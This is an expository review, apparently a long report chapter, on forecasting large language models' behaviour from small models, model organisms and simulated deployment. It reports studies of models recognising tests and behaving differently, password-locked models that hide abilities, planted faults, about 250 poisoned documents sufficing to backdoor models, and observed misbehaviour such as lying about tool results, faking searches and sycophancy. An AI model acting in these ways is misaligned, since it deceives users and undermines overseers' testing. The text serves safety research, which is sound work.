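A developer who only has to choose between two designs can tolerate large errors in the predicted scores, as long as the better design has the higher prediction. Suppose two training mixtures would give a large model scores of 50 and 53. The developer would choose the better mixture with forecasts of 40 and 44, which are too low by 10 and 9 points, but the worse one with forecasts of 52 and 51, which are each off by only 2.

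Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which training text will produce the better large model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. They called the share of pairs for which this was true "decision accuracy". Random choice would score 50 per cent.

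Ranking the collections with models of 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80 per cent of the 300 pairs. Eight methods that fitted trends to several sizes did no better for the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot predict a crossover, in which one collection is better for small models and the other for large ones. Fitted trends can do so in principle, but their errors apparently cancelled out this advantage. Magnusson and colleagues saw many curves cross, though they found it hard to separate true crossovers from noise. Even at the largest size, scores on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between repeated runs on the same text.

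Small models could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about one hundred-thousandth of the compute that less predictable tasks required. On BoolQ, predictions were hardly better than chance until the researchers based them on partly trained versions of the large models themselves.

Heineman and colleagues explain much of this difference with two quantities, signal and noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies between its last few checkpoints, divided by its average. Suppose small models trained on different texts score from 30 to 40, with an average of 35, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.7 across its last few checkpoints. The signal is about 0.29 and the noise is 0.02, so their ratio is about 14. If the standard deviation were 7, the ratio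 would be about 1.4 and the ranking would depend largely on chance.

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. Noise in the large model's score correlated with the error of scaling-law predictions at 0.65. A high ratio means a benchmark separates the small models clearly, but their ranking could still change at a larger size.

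Developers can improve a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio without training more models. Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's scores over its last few checkpoints, which raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. They also found that 16 of MMLU's subjects, chosen for their high ratios, gave higher decision accuracy than the whole benchmark.

Replacing accuracy with bits per byte produced the largest gains. Bits per byte measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The change raised decision accuracy on 90 per cent of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, where small models solve almost none of the problems, decision accuracy rose from 46 to 77 per cent. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found smoother trends with bits per byte than with accuracy in models with 153 million to 1.5 billion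 parameters.

However, Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte to judge the large models as well as the small ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested a harder inference, from the probability of correct answers in small models to the accuracy of large ones. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80 per cent on two programming benchmarks. It stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks, and exceeded 80 per cent there only when they also judged the large models by the probability of correct answers. The training text that makes correct solutions more probable is therefore not always the text that helps a large model solve the most problems.

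A ranking is not enough for the company in any case, because its decision depends on the size of the gain.

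## Studying safety-relevant behaviour in small or purpose-built AI models

A company planning a 100-billion-parameter model also needs to know whether the model will flatter users, reveal private text or behave differently when it recognises a test. The company can study such behaviour in two kinds of stand-in. A smaller model trained in the same way may show whether the large model is likely to have a fault. A model organism is a model that researchers build or choose because it shows a particular fault, mostly to learn how the fault works and whether their safety methods can detect or remove it.

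*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of AI safety research priorities, compares AI model organisms to mice that medical researchers give a disease in order to test treatments. However, the reasons biologists have for generalising from mice may not apply to AI model organisms.

### Why biologists can generalise from a fruit fly

In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University worked out basic mechanisms of heredity in fruit flies and applied its findings to moths, pigeons, cats and several plants. In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie ask what justified extending the findings to other species. They argue that a fruit fly does not work like an ordinary theoretical model.

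Their example of an ordinary model is Vito Volterra's equations for predators and prey. Fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped during the First World War, and afterwards predators made up a larger share of the fish. Volterra described an imaginary sea in which predators reduce the number of prey and prey allow predators to multiply, and left out almost everything else. His equations implied that fishing favours the prey, so a pause in fishing should favour the predators. Because Volterra had chosen every feature of his model, he knew which ones produced the result and could ask whether real fisheries shared them.

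A fruit fly is a specimen from a wider class of organisms, and nobody designed it to resemble the others. Levy and Currie describe two ways to justify generalising from such a specimen. One is circumstantial evidence that the class is fairly uniform. For example, in 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used experiments on a giant nerve fibre in squid to explain how nerve impulses work. They suggested that the mechanism might be widespread, because changing the amounts of sodium and potassium had similar effects on tissue from frogs, crustaceans and other organisms.

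The other justification is shared descent. Two species may have kept a mechanism from their common ancestor, and evolution is less likely to have changed the more basic mechanisms. This helps explain why findings about heredity carry over from flies to cats, while even rats and mice differ in how their livers dispose of aflatoxin.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports that Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli object to this account's appeal to ancestry because it neglects how scientists work with model organisms, including the techniques and shared conventions they have developed. The entry adds that ancestry is a less straightforward guide when the organism and the target have lived in different environments.

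### What could connect one AI model to another

Levy and Currie regard inference from shared ancestry as unique to biology, or nearly so. Two language models that different companies train from scratch have no common ancestor, but some models do have something like one. Developers often fine-tune several versions of the same pretrained model, and they can also distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it.

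Unrelated models may still be alike because they were made in similar ways. Most language models learn to predict text from overlapping collections of web pages, using similar architectures. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite evidence that models' internal representations also become more alike as the models grow. If this holds for the features behind a fault, it could support extrapolation between models, as conserved mechanisms do between species in biology.

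However, developers can change anything about a model's training between releases, whereas basic biological mechanisms tend to stay the same as species evolve. A finding is therefore more likely to carry over if it depends on something almost all developers do, such as pretraining on web text, than if it depends on how a particular company trained its model to treat users.

Researchers can choose which fault to train into a model, but they usually do not know how the trained network produces it, so they cannot check whether the final system shares the features responsible. Unless the two models have a common origin, researchers have to rely on circumstantial evidence that models of different sizes and families behave alike.

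### Worst-case, natural and constructed model organisms

Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, divides AI model organisms by their purpose. They also support different conclusions.

| Type | How researchers make it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Make the fault as hard as possible to detect or remove | A bound on how difficult the real problem will be |
| Natural | Make a plausible change to ordinary training and observe the effect | A claim that such training can produce the fault |
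| Constructed | Train the fault in directly, by whatever means work | An estimate of how a model with the fault would behave |

A password-locked model is a worst-case model organism. Researchers train it to perform badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password, and other researchers then try to bring out the hidden ability without the password. If their method works on the hardest case, it should also work on an easier one. The same reasoning applies to a reactor test facility whose conditions are more severe than the plant's in every respect. The argument fails if the final system is harder in some way that nobody considered.

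A commenter on Ward's post called it bad security practice to hope that the model organism is harder than the real case. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe that it is. Such reasons are easier to find when the target system is similar in ability to the organism. A password-locked model hides its skill in one fixed way, while a much more capable model might adapt to the testers' method.

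Some model organisms develop a fault that researchers did not deliberately train into them. For example, models fine-tuned on a narrow task have misbehaved on unrelated ones. One such case is enough to show that ordinary-looking training can have this effect. But model organisms cannot show that a fault will never occur. If researchers try ten changes to training and none produces the fault, an eleventh still might. Monkeys tolerated the drug TGN1412 and gave false reassurance for a similar reason, because the drug harmed humans through a biological pathway that the monkeys lacked.

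Constructed model organisms support the most ambitious conclusions, but they also need to be the most similar to the target system. For example, researchers have trained models on false facts to see how a system that believed those facts would behave. No company would train a product this way, so the organism's behaviour may reflect the unusual training. Ward suggests building several organisms by independent methods and trusting the behaviour they have in common. This reduces the risk of being misled by the quirks of one method, but it doesn't help with a limitation they all share, such as being much less capable than the target. Repeating the Space Shuttle's tests in different wind tunnels had the same weakness, because the air was too cool in all of them.

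### Carrying a correction from a small model to a larger one

Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian want governments to require AI developers to publish a small "analog" of each leading model within three months of the original's release. The developer would train the analog on the same data and distil it from the original, giving it 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog, and the developer could apply them to the original.

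The proposal depends on such methods working at both sizes. The main evidence that Upadhyay and colleagues cite concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values as it runs to make some behaviour more or less likely. In work by Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues, a vector from a model with 0.5 billion parameters suppressed a fault that researchers had planted. They then translated the vector for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for one from a different family with 3 billion. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the fault's frequency fell from about 100 per cent to below 5 per cent in both, within 2 percentage points of the results from vectors made specifically for the larger models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal and toxicity, the translated vectors typically performed within 5 to 10 per cent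 of the specially made ones.

A second group, Lee and colleagues, moved seven steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion. The transferred vectors reproduced the effect of the larger model's own vectors at a range of strengths. The group also used a vector from GPT-2 Large to reduce toxic output in the larger GPT-2 XL by 20 to 25 per cent, the same reduction it produced in the smaller model.

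These results are good evidence that related features control the same behaviour in models of somewhat different sizes. But the transfers covered at most an eightfold increase in parameters, while an analog with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the original's parameters would be 20 to 200 times smaller. Upadhyay and colleagues expect a correction found in a model with 1 billion parameters to work in models with 70 or even 700 billion, which is a much longer extrapolation than the tests support.

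The researchers also needed both models to translate a vector between them, so a company could translate a vector to a model it had already trained but not to one it was only planning. And a vector that suppresses a fault in two models does not show whether a third will have the fault.

### Whether larger models are better at recognising tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during tests. If the ability grew predictably with size, developers could estimate from small models how far to trust tests of a large one.

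Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report such a trend. They describe their study as covering 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model they collected the internal values produced by 203 pairs of prompts, in which one version suggested a test and the other ordinary use. From these they calculated a direction,

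v = (m_test − m_use)/‖m_test − m_use‖,

where m_test and m_use are the average internal values for the two versions. This direction serves as a probe. Researchers measure how far a new prompt's internal values lie along v and use the result to classify the prompt.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the probes on 400 other prompts and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The distance of AUROC from 0.5 grew with model size, and they describe this growth as a power law that lets developers forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

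The evidence for a power law is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because those models may have seen benchmark questions in training. They name only ten models from the other families, and only one of those families has more than two sizes. They did not report testing the fit on a model size that was held out from it. The distance from 0.5 also cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must eventually break down.

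In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied much the same method to more model sizes within each family, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

| Family | Parameters | Probe's AUROC | Model's accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
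| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

As model size increased, the probe's success rose and fell in Qwen 2.5 and declined steadily in Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, chance variation in each AUROC is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the drop between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models is probably real, but the difference between the two largest may not be. Manek also looked for signs that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts and found none, which weakens the reason for excluding those models. His Gemma models are from an earlier generation than those Chaudhary and colleagues used, so both studies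 may be right about the models they tested. A developer who fitted a trend to one model family could therefore be badly wrong about another.

The Qwen model with the highest AUROC had the lowest accuracy when asked, so the probe found information that the model did not use in its answer.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, questions whether such probes detect awareness of tests. She trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter model, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and users' messages as examples of ordinary use. When she rewrote ordinary messages in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classed 94.5 per cent of them as tests, but it classed none of the conversational test prompts as tests. She then trained a second probe on examples whose format did not indicate which were tests, and the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2 per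 cent. She checked this probe on other prompts from the same collections as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise those collections.

Devbunova's result shows that a high AUROC is not enough to establish that a model recognises tests. Her training prompts differed from the 203 pairs on which the power law is based, so we cannot conclude from her result that the law is an artefact of format.

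How models recognise tests may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models rely on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its content. "Larger" here means at most about 14 billion parameters. Manek found a related change inside the networks. In the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the probe worked best near the last layer, while in those with 14 and 32 billion it worked best near the first. He cautions that a probe shows where information is easy to read, which may not be where the model uses it.

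If the mechanism by which models recognise a test changes with size, comparing the causal steps in small and large models would reveal a difference that a smooth curve of results against model size could hide. Without that comparison, developers could remove every sign of a benchmark's format, find that a small model no longer recognised the test, and wrongly conclude that a large model would not recognise it either.

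### Planning ability and the avoidance of danger

A larger model can look safer because it has become more competent. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, with models that plan a robot's actions. In one task, the robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table and putting it in a closed drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The model has to work out the danger for itself, and a program checks each plan against fixed rules.

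Zhang and colleagues measured three things on 1,044 difficult tasks. Feasibility, F, is the share of plans that achieve the goal. Safety, S, is the share that achieve it without danger. Safety intention, SI, is the share that avoid danger whether or not the plan would work. Among 18 openly available models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, each tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and only 4.5 in safety intention. Across all 23 models in the study, they found that

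S ≈ F × SI.

Feasibility rose from 0.5 per cent in the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52.5 per cent in the one with 405 billion, and safety intention rose from 41.4 to 52.0 per cent. The formula gives a rate of safe, workable plans of about 0.2 per cent for the small model and 27 per cent for the large one. But the rate of dangerous workable plans also rises, from about 0.3 to 25 per cent. A developer who measured only S would see a large improvement in safety, although the robot could also carry out many more dangerous plans.

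The trend did not hold for every model. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, reached a safety intention of 81.4 per cent, and two of Google's Gemini models exceeded 70 per cent. None of the open models exceeded 57 per cent. At 4.5 points for each tenfold increase in size, the best of them would have to be more than 100,000 times larger to match GPT-5, so the difference must come largely from something other than size. Reasoning at length before answering does not explain it alone, because this raised the safety score of one DeepSeek model by 37.4 points but lowered the scores of two Qwen models. The 18 open models also differed in their training data and design, so even among them the slopes do not isolate the effect of size.

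### When the effect of size changes sign

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) compared sycophancy across three generations of Google's Gemini models. He gave eight models 350 prompts designed to invite agreement or praise, with and without instructions to resist. Another AI model scored the 8,830 responses from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5.

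In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, averaging 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0, the Pro models averaged 1.46 and Flash 1.53. A developer who extrapolated the effect of size from generation 2.5 to 3.0 would have predicted the wrong direction.

The second difference is small and has an exception. When users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities and the models had no instructions to resist, Pro was worse than Flash in both generations, scoring 4.15 against 3.66 in generation 2.5 and, in its preview version, 3.19 against 2.64 in generation 3.0. The reversal therefore depends partly on which prompts are included in the average.

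The scoring has weaknesses too. The main judge was one of the Gemini models under test, and the five human raters who checked it included Keough and three members of one family. A judge from another company gave lower scores but agreed with 93.3 per cent of the verdicts on whether a model had refused. Google does not publish the models' sizes, and Pro and Flash may differ in other ways. A short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the overall average from 2.21 to 1.16, a drop several times the difference between Pro and Flash. For a behaviour this sensitive to instructions and training, a small model from the same generation is probably a better guide than a trend from an earlier generation.

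### Choosing what to hold fixed as models grow

Researchers who compare models of several sizes must decide what to hold constant, much as engineers decide which ratio to match in a scale model. The wrong choice can make a large model appear safer than it is.

Earlier studies of harmful documents in pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that the effect depended on the number of harmful documents rather than their share of the data. About 250 documents produced a similar fault at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

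If the share of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a model had stayed fixed, a model trained on 20 times the data would have needed 5,000 of them. The same 250 were enough, so extrapolating from the share would have made the large model seem much harder to corrupt than it was. The result covers models up to 13 billion parameters, and assuming that the number stays constant for much larger models would be a further extrapolation. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to vary both the number and the share in small experiments before assuming that either one determines the outcome.

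### Putting a fault in by fine-tuning

Researchers create most model organisms by fine-tuning a fault into an existing model, because pretraining a new one for each experiment would cost too much. The faults that worry developers would arise while they train their own models, and might take a different form.

König and colleagues call fine-tuning a proxy treatment when it replaces a change to pretraining. The two may have different effects. With private text, for example, fine-tuning overstates how much the model would memorise in pretraining. A developer who relied on the fine-tuned result might accept a less capable model to prevent an unlikely leak.

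In that case researchers know the direction of the error, but for other faults they often don't. A fault introduced by a short burst of fine-tuning might be shallow, and so easier to remove with further training than one that built up over months. It might also be more extreme than a natural fault and therefore easier to detect. In both cases a safety method would perform better on the model organism than on the target. But if researchers deliberately made the fault hard to remove, the method could perform worse on the model organism.

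Medical researchers face a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers who study schizophrenia or autism in animals often reproduce a single measurable trait, such as poor working memory, but not the cause of the disorder. A trait with a different cause may be good enough for testing whether a method can detect the trait, but it is much less suitable for testing a treatment that acts on the disorder's cause.

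Researchers can partly check whether fine-tuning is a good substitute for pretraining by using small models, which are affordable to pretrain. They can produce the same fault in one model by pretraining and in another by fine-tuning, then test whether safety methods affect it the same way in both. The poisoning study made a similar comparison and found that the number of poisoned documents also determined whether fine-tuning produced the fault. Fine-tuning was therefore a good substitute for pretraining on that question, although it is a poor one for measuring memorisation.

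### Whether the findings will apply to far more capable systems

Some AI safety researchers expect experiments on model organisms to contribute almost nothing to making very advanced AI safe. In online discussions, they argue that today's models are so unlike very advanced AI that findings will not carry over even to moderately stronger models. They also object that this research concentrates on models that scheme or deceive strategically, because they think even a perfect understanding of that fault would leave most of the risk in place.

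The evidence on size gives the first argument some support. Trends in evaluation awareness differed between model families, and the effect of size on sycophancy reversed within one company's products. The models compared differed far less from each other than current models differ from a system that surpasses people at most tasks. The steering-vector results count against the strongest version of the argument, because the corrections also worked in models several times larger and, in one case, in a different family.

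In reply, one researcher accepted the point about current model organisms but had more hope for future ones. Researchers could study systems that are more capable and act more independently than today's but are still well short of superhuman. They would look for general regularities in how training shapes a system's values, and combine those with other knowledge to build a theory that might cover stronger systems. They would not assume that any particular result carries over. The researcher was still not very hopeful about this approach, and thought that such a science might prove as difficult as psychology.

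This reply changes the purpose of the experiments. Physicists rely on the theory of atoms to apply measurements of heated iron to the Earth's core. Applying results from small models to the final system would similarly require a theory of how training shapes values, which does not exist yet and would need support from many kinds of model.

The second objection does not rule out more modest uses. Researchers can still use a natural model organism to refute a company's claim that its training method cannot produce a certain fault, and a detector that fails on today's models should not be trusted on stronger ones without new evidence. As capabilities rise, researchers can also test the sceptics' prediction by recording what a model organism leads them to expect of the next generation of models and comparing that with how those models behave.

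## Testing an AI model before release with earlier versions and past conversations

Once the company has trained its 100-billion-parameter model, it can test that model directly. But the decision to release it depends on how it will behave when millions of people use it. The company has to predict this from a few thousand test prompts, although users will send billions of messages. The version under test may also differ from the version that users get, because developers often keep training a model while testers examine it.

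Test prompts tend to be unrepresentative of real use. Developers write or select many of them to provoke a particular fault, so the share of bad replies in testing is a poor guide to how often the fault will occur in ordinary conversations. The model may also recognise an artificial prompt as a test and behave differently.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI tries to avoid both problems by reusing conversations that people had with its previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method in five steps.

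1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

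Let r(X) be the rate of some misbehaviour when people really use model X, and r(X → Y) the rate when X answers conversations that people had with an older model, Y. The method assumes that r(X → Y) is close to r(X).

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify the users. The conversations were with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a web search, and used another AI model to grade the replies. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

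For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main analysis uses the later forecasts, which were made without knowledge of the results but too late to inform the release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

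OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behavior is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The team also asked whether the method could predict which misbehaviours would become more common. It compared the simulation with a test that OpenAI already used for release decisions, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent), and the older test in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the older test's six errors concerned extremism, where its prompts produced no unsafe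 replies from any model and so could not detect a change.

But a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the older test 16 times.

The team's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a harder baseline, the assumption that GPT-5.4's rates would be the same as GPT-5.2's. The results did not support this. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so a result at least this favourable would be likely even if the two methods were equally good. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where it was most needed.

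Some of the individual forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
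| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it also predicted that invented facts and calculator hacking (using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search) would become rarer, and both became more common. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

OpenAI first saw calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The team later searched simulated conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour and found that this search would have revealed the problem before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

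### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2)/r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4)/r(5.4)].

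The first bracketed ratio compares the same model, in the same simulation, on old and new conversations. The second compares the simulation with real use. Errors in the two can partly cancel.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. It says it has since fixed this difference. Developers can look for such errors before a release by replaying the old model's conversations with that same model and comparing the results with the model's known record.

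### Whether future users will resemble past ones

Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations helps predict how GPT-5.4 will behave only if people use the two models in similar ways. A new model may attract different users or lead existing users to attempt harder tasks. New tools, world events and the school year can also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's own adjustments during those weeks may explain some of the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

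Williams and colleagues studied successive releases in one series of models, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. The 2.5-fold figure therefore applies to modest changes in a model, while developers have most reason to worry about larger ones.

The simulation also stops after one reply. If a new model encourages a user's delusion in that reply, the user's response may lead to something worse, which the simulation will miss. The team reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in preliminary experiments.

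Simulations can also miss rare behaviours. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a behaviour with exactly that frequency has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

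### Recognition of tests, and the grader

Replayed conversations seem to solve much of the problem of models recognising tests, a problem some researchers expect to grow with model size. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. It gave the same label to at least 98.9 per cent of the conversations in each group of ordinary tests, apparently because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

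The accuracy figures depend on the grader as well. The same AI model graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it overlooks some kind of deception, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are too low. For several behaviours, the grader also relied on reading the tested model's reasoning. A future model that reasons less openly could mislead the grader both before and after release.

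OpenAI developed the method, chose the behaviours, graded the replies and checked the forecasts against data that outsiders cannot see. It did publish the failure of its main hypothesis, and it corrected a mistake in the previous model's recorded rate of invented facts even though the mistake had made the simulation look better. These are good reasons to take the results seriously, but an independent test would be better evidence.

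### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers could run a similar simulation on WildChat, a public collection of about 1 million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private conversations. Predictions from the public data were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

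That is a surprisingly good result for conversations two or three years old, but results were weaker for tasks in which a model uses tools or works through many steps. Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) used the same data with five OpenAI models and found errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with such tasks than for the rest. People in 2023 mostly used these models for short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

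Auditors outside the company usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. In the Williams study, the average error factor for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader had no access to this reasoning, although the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled without access.

### Simulating the tools

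A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. Developers cannot safely replay such a task on live systems, because an unreleased model might delete or leak data, causing the harm they are trying to predict. They also cannot easily restore every outside service to its earlier state.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change anything on them.

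To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and judge, so the judge may have missed mistakes the simulator tended to make.

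Comparing a model's behaviour in simulation and in real use gives better evidence. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat its own past tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use. This shows that the simulation can reproduce a known rate of misbehaviour. However, a new model may approach a task differently, which makes the tools' original responses less useful to the simulator.

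### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A prompt that produces a safe reply once may produce a harmful one later, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. The model complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent.

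Each prompt therefore has some probability, p, of producing the harmful behaviour, even if no harmful reply appears in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be among many more. They first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow

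log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the worst should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

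| Number of prompts | Power of ten | Chance that the worst prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But someone who found the worst of 100,000 prompts would need only about 60 tries, on average, to see a failure.

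Many prompts that are each unlikely to produce the behaviour can also create a large risk together. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

### How well the rare-failure forecasts worked

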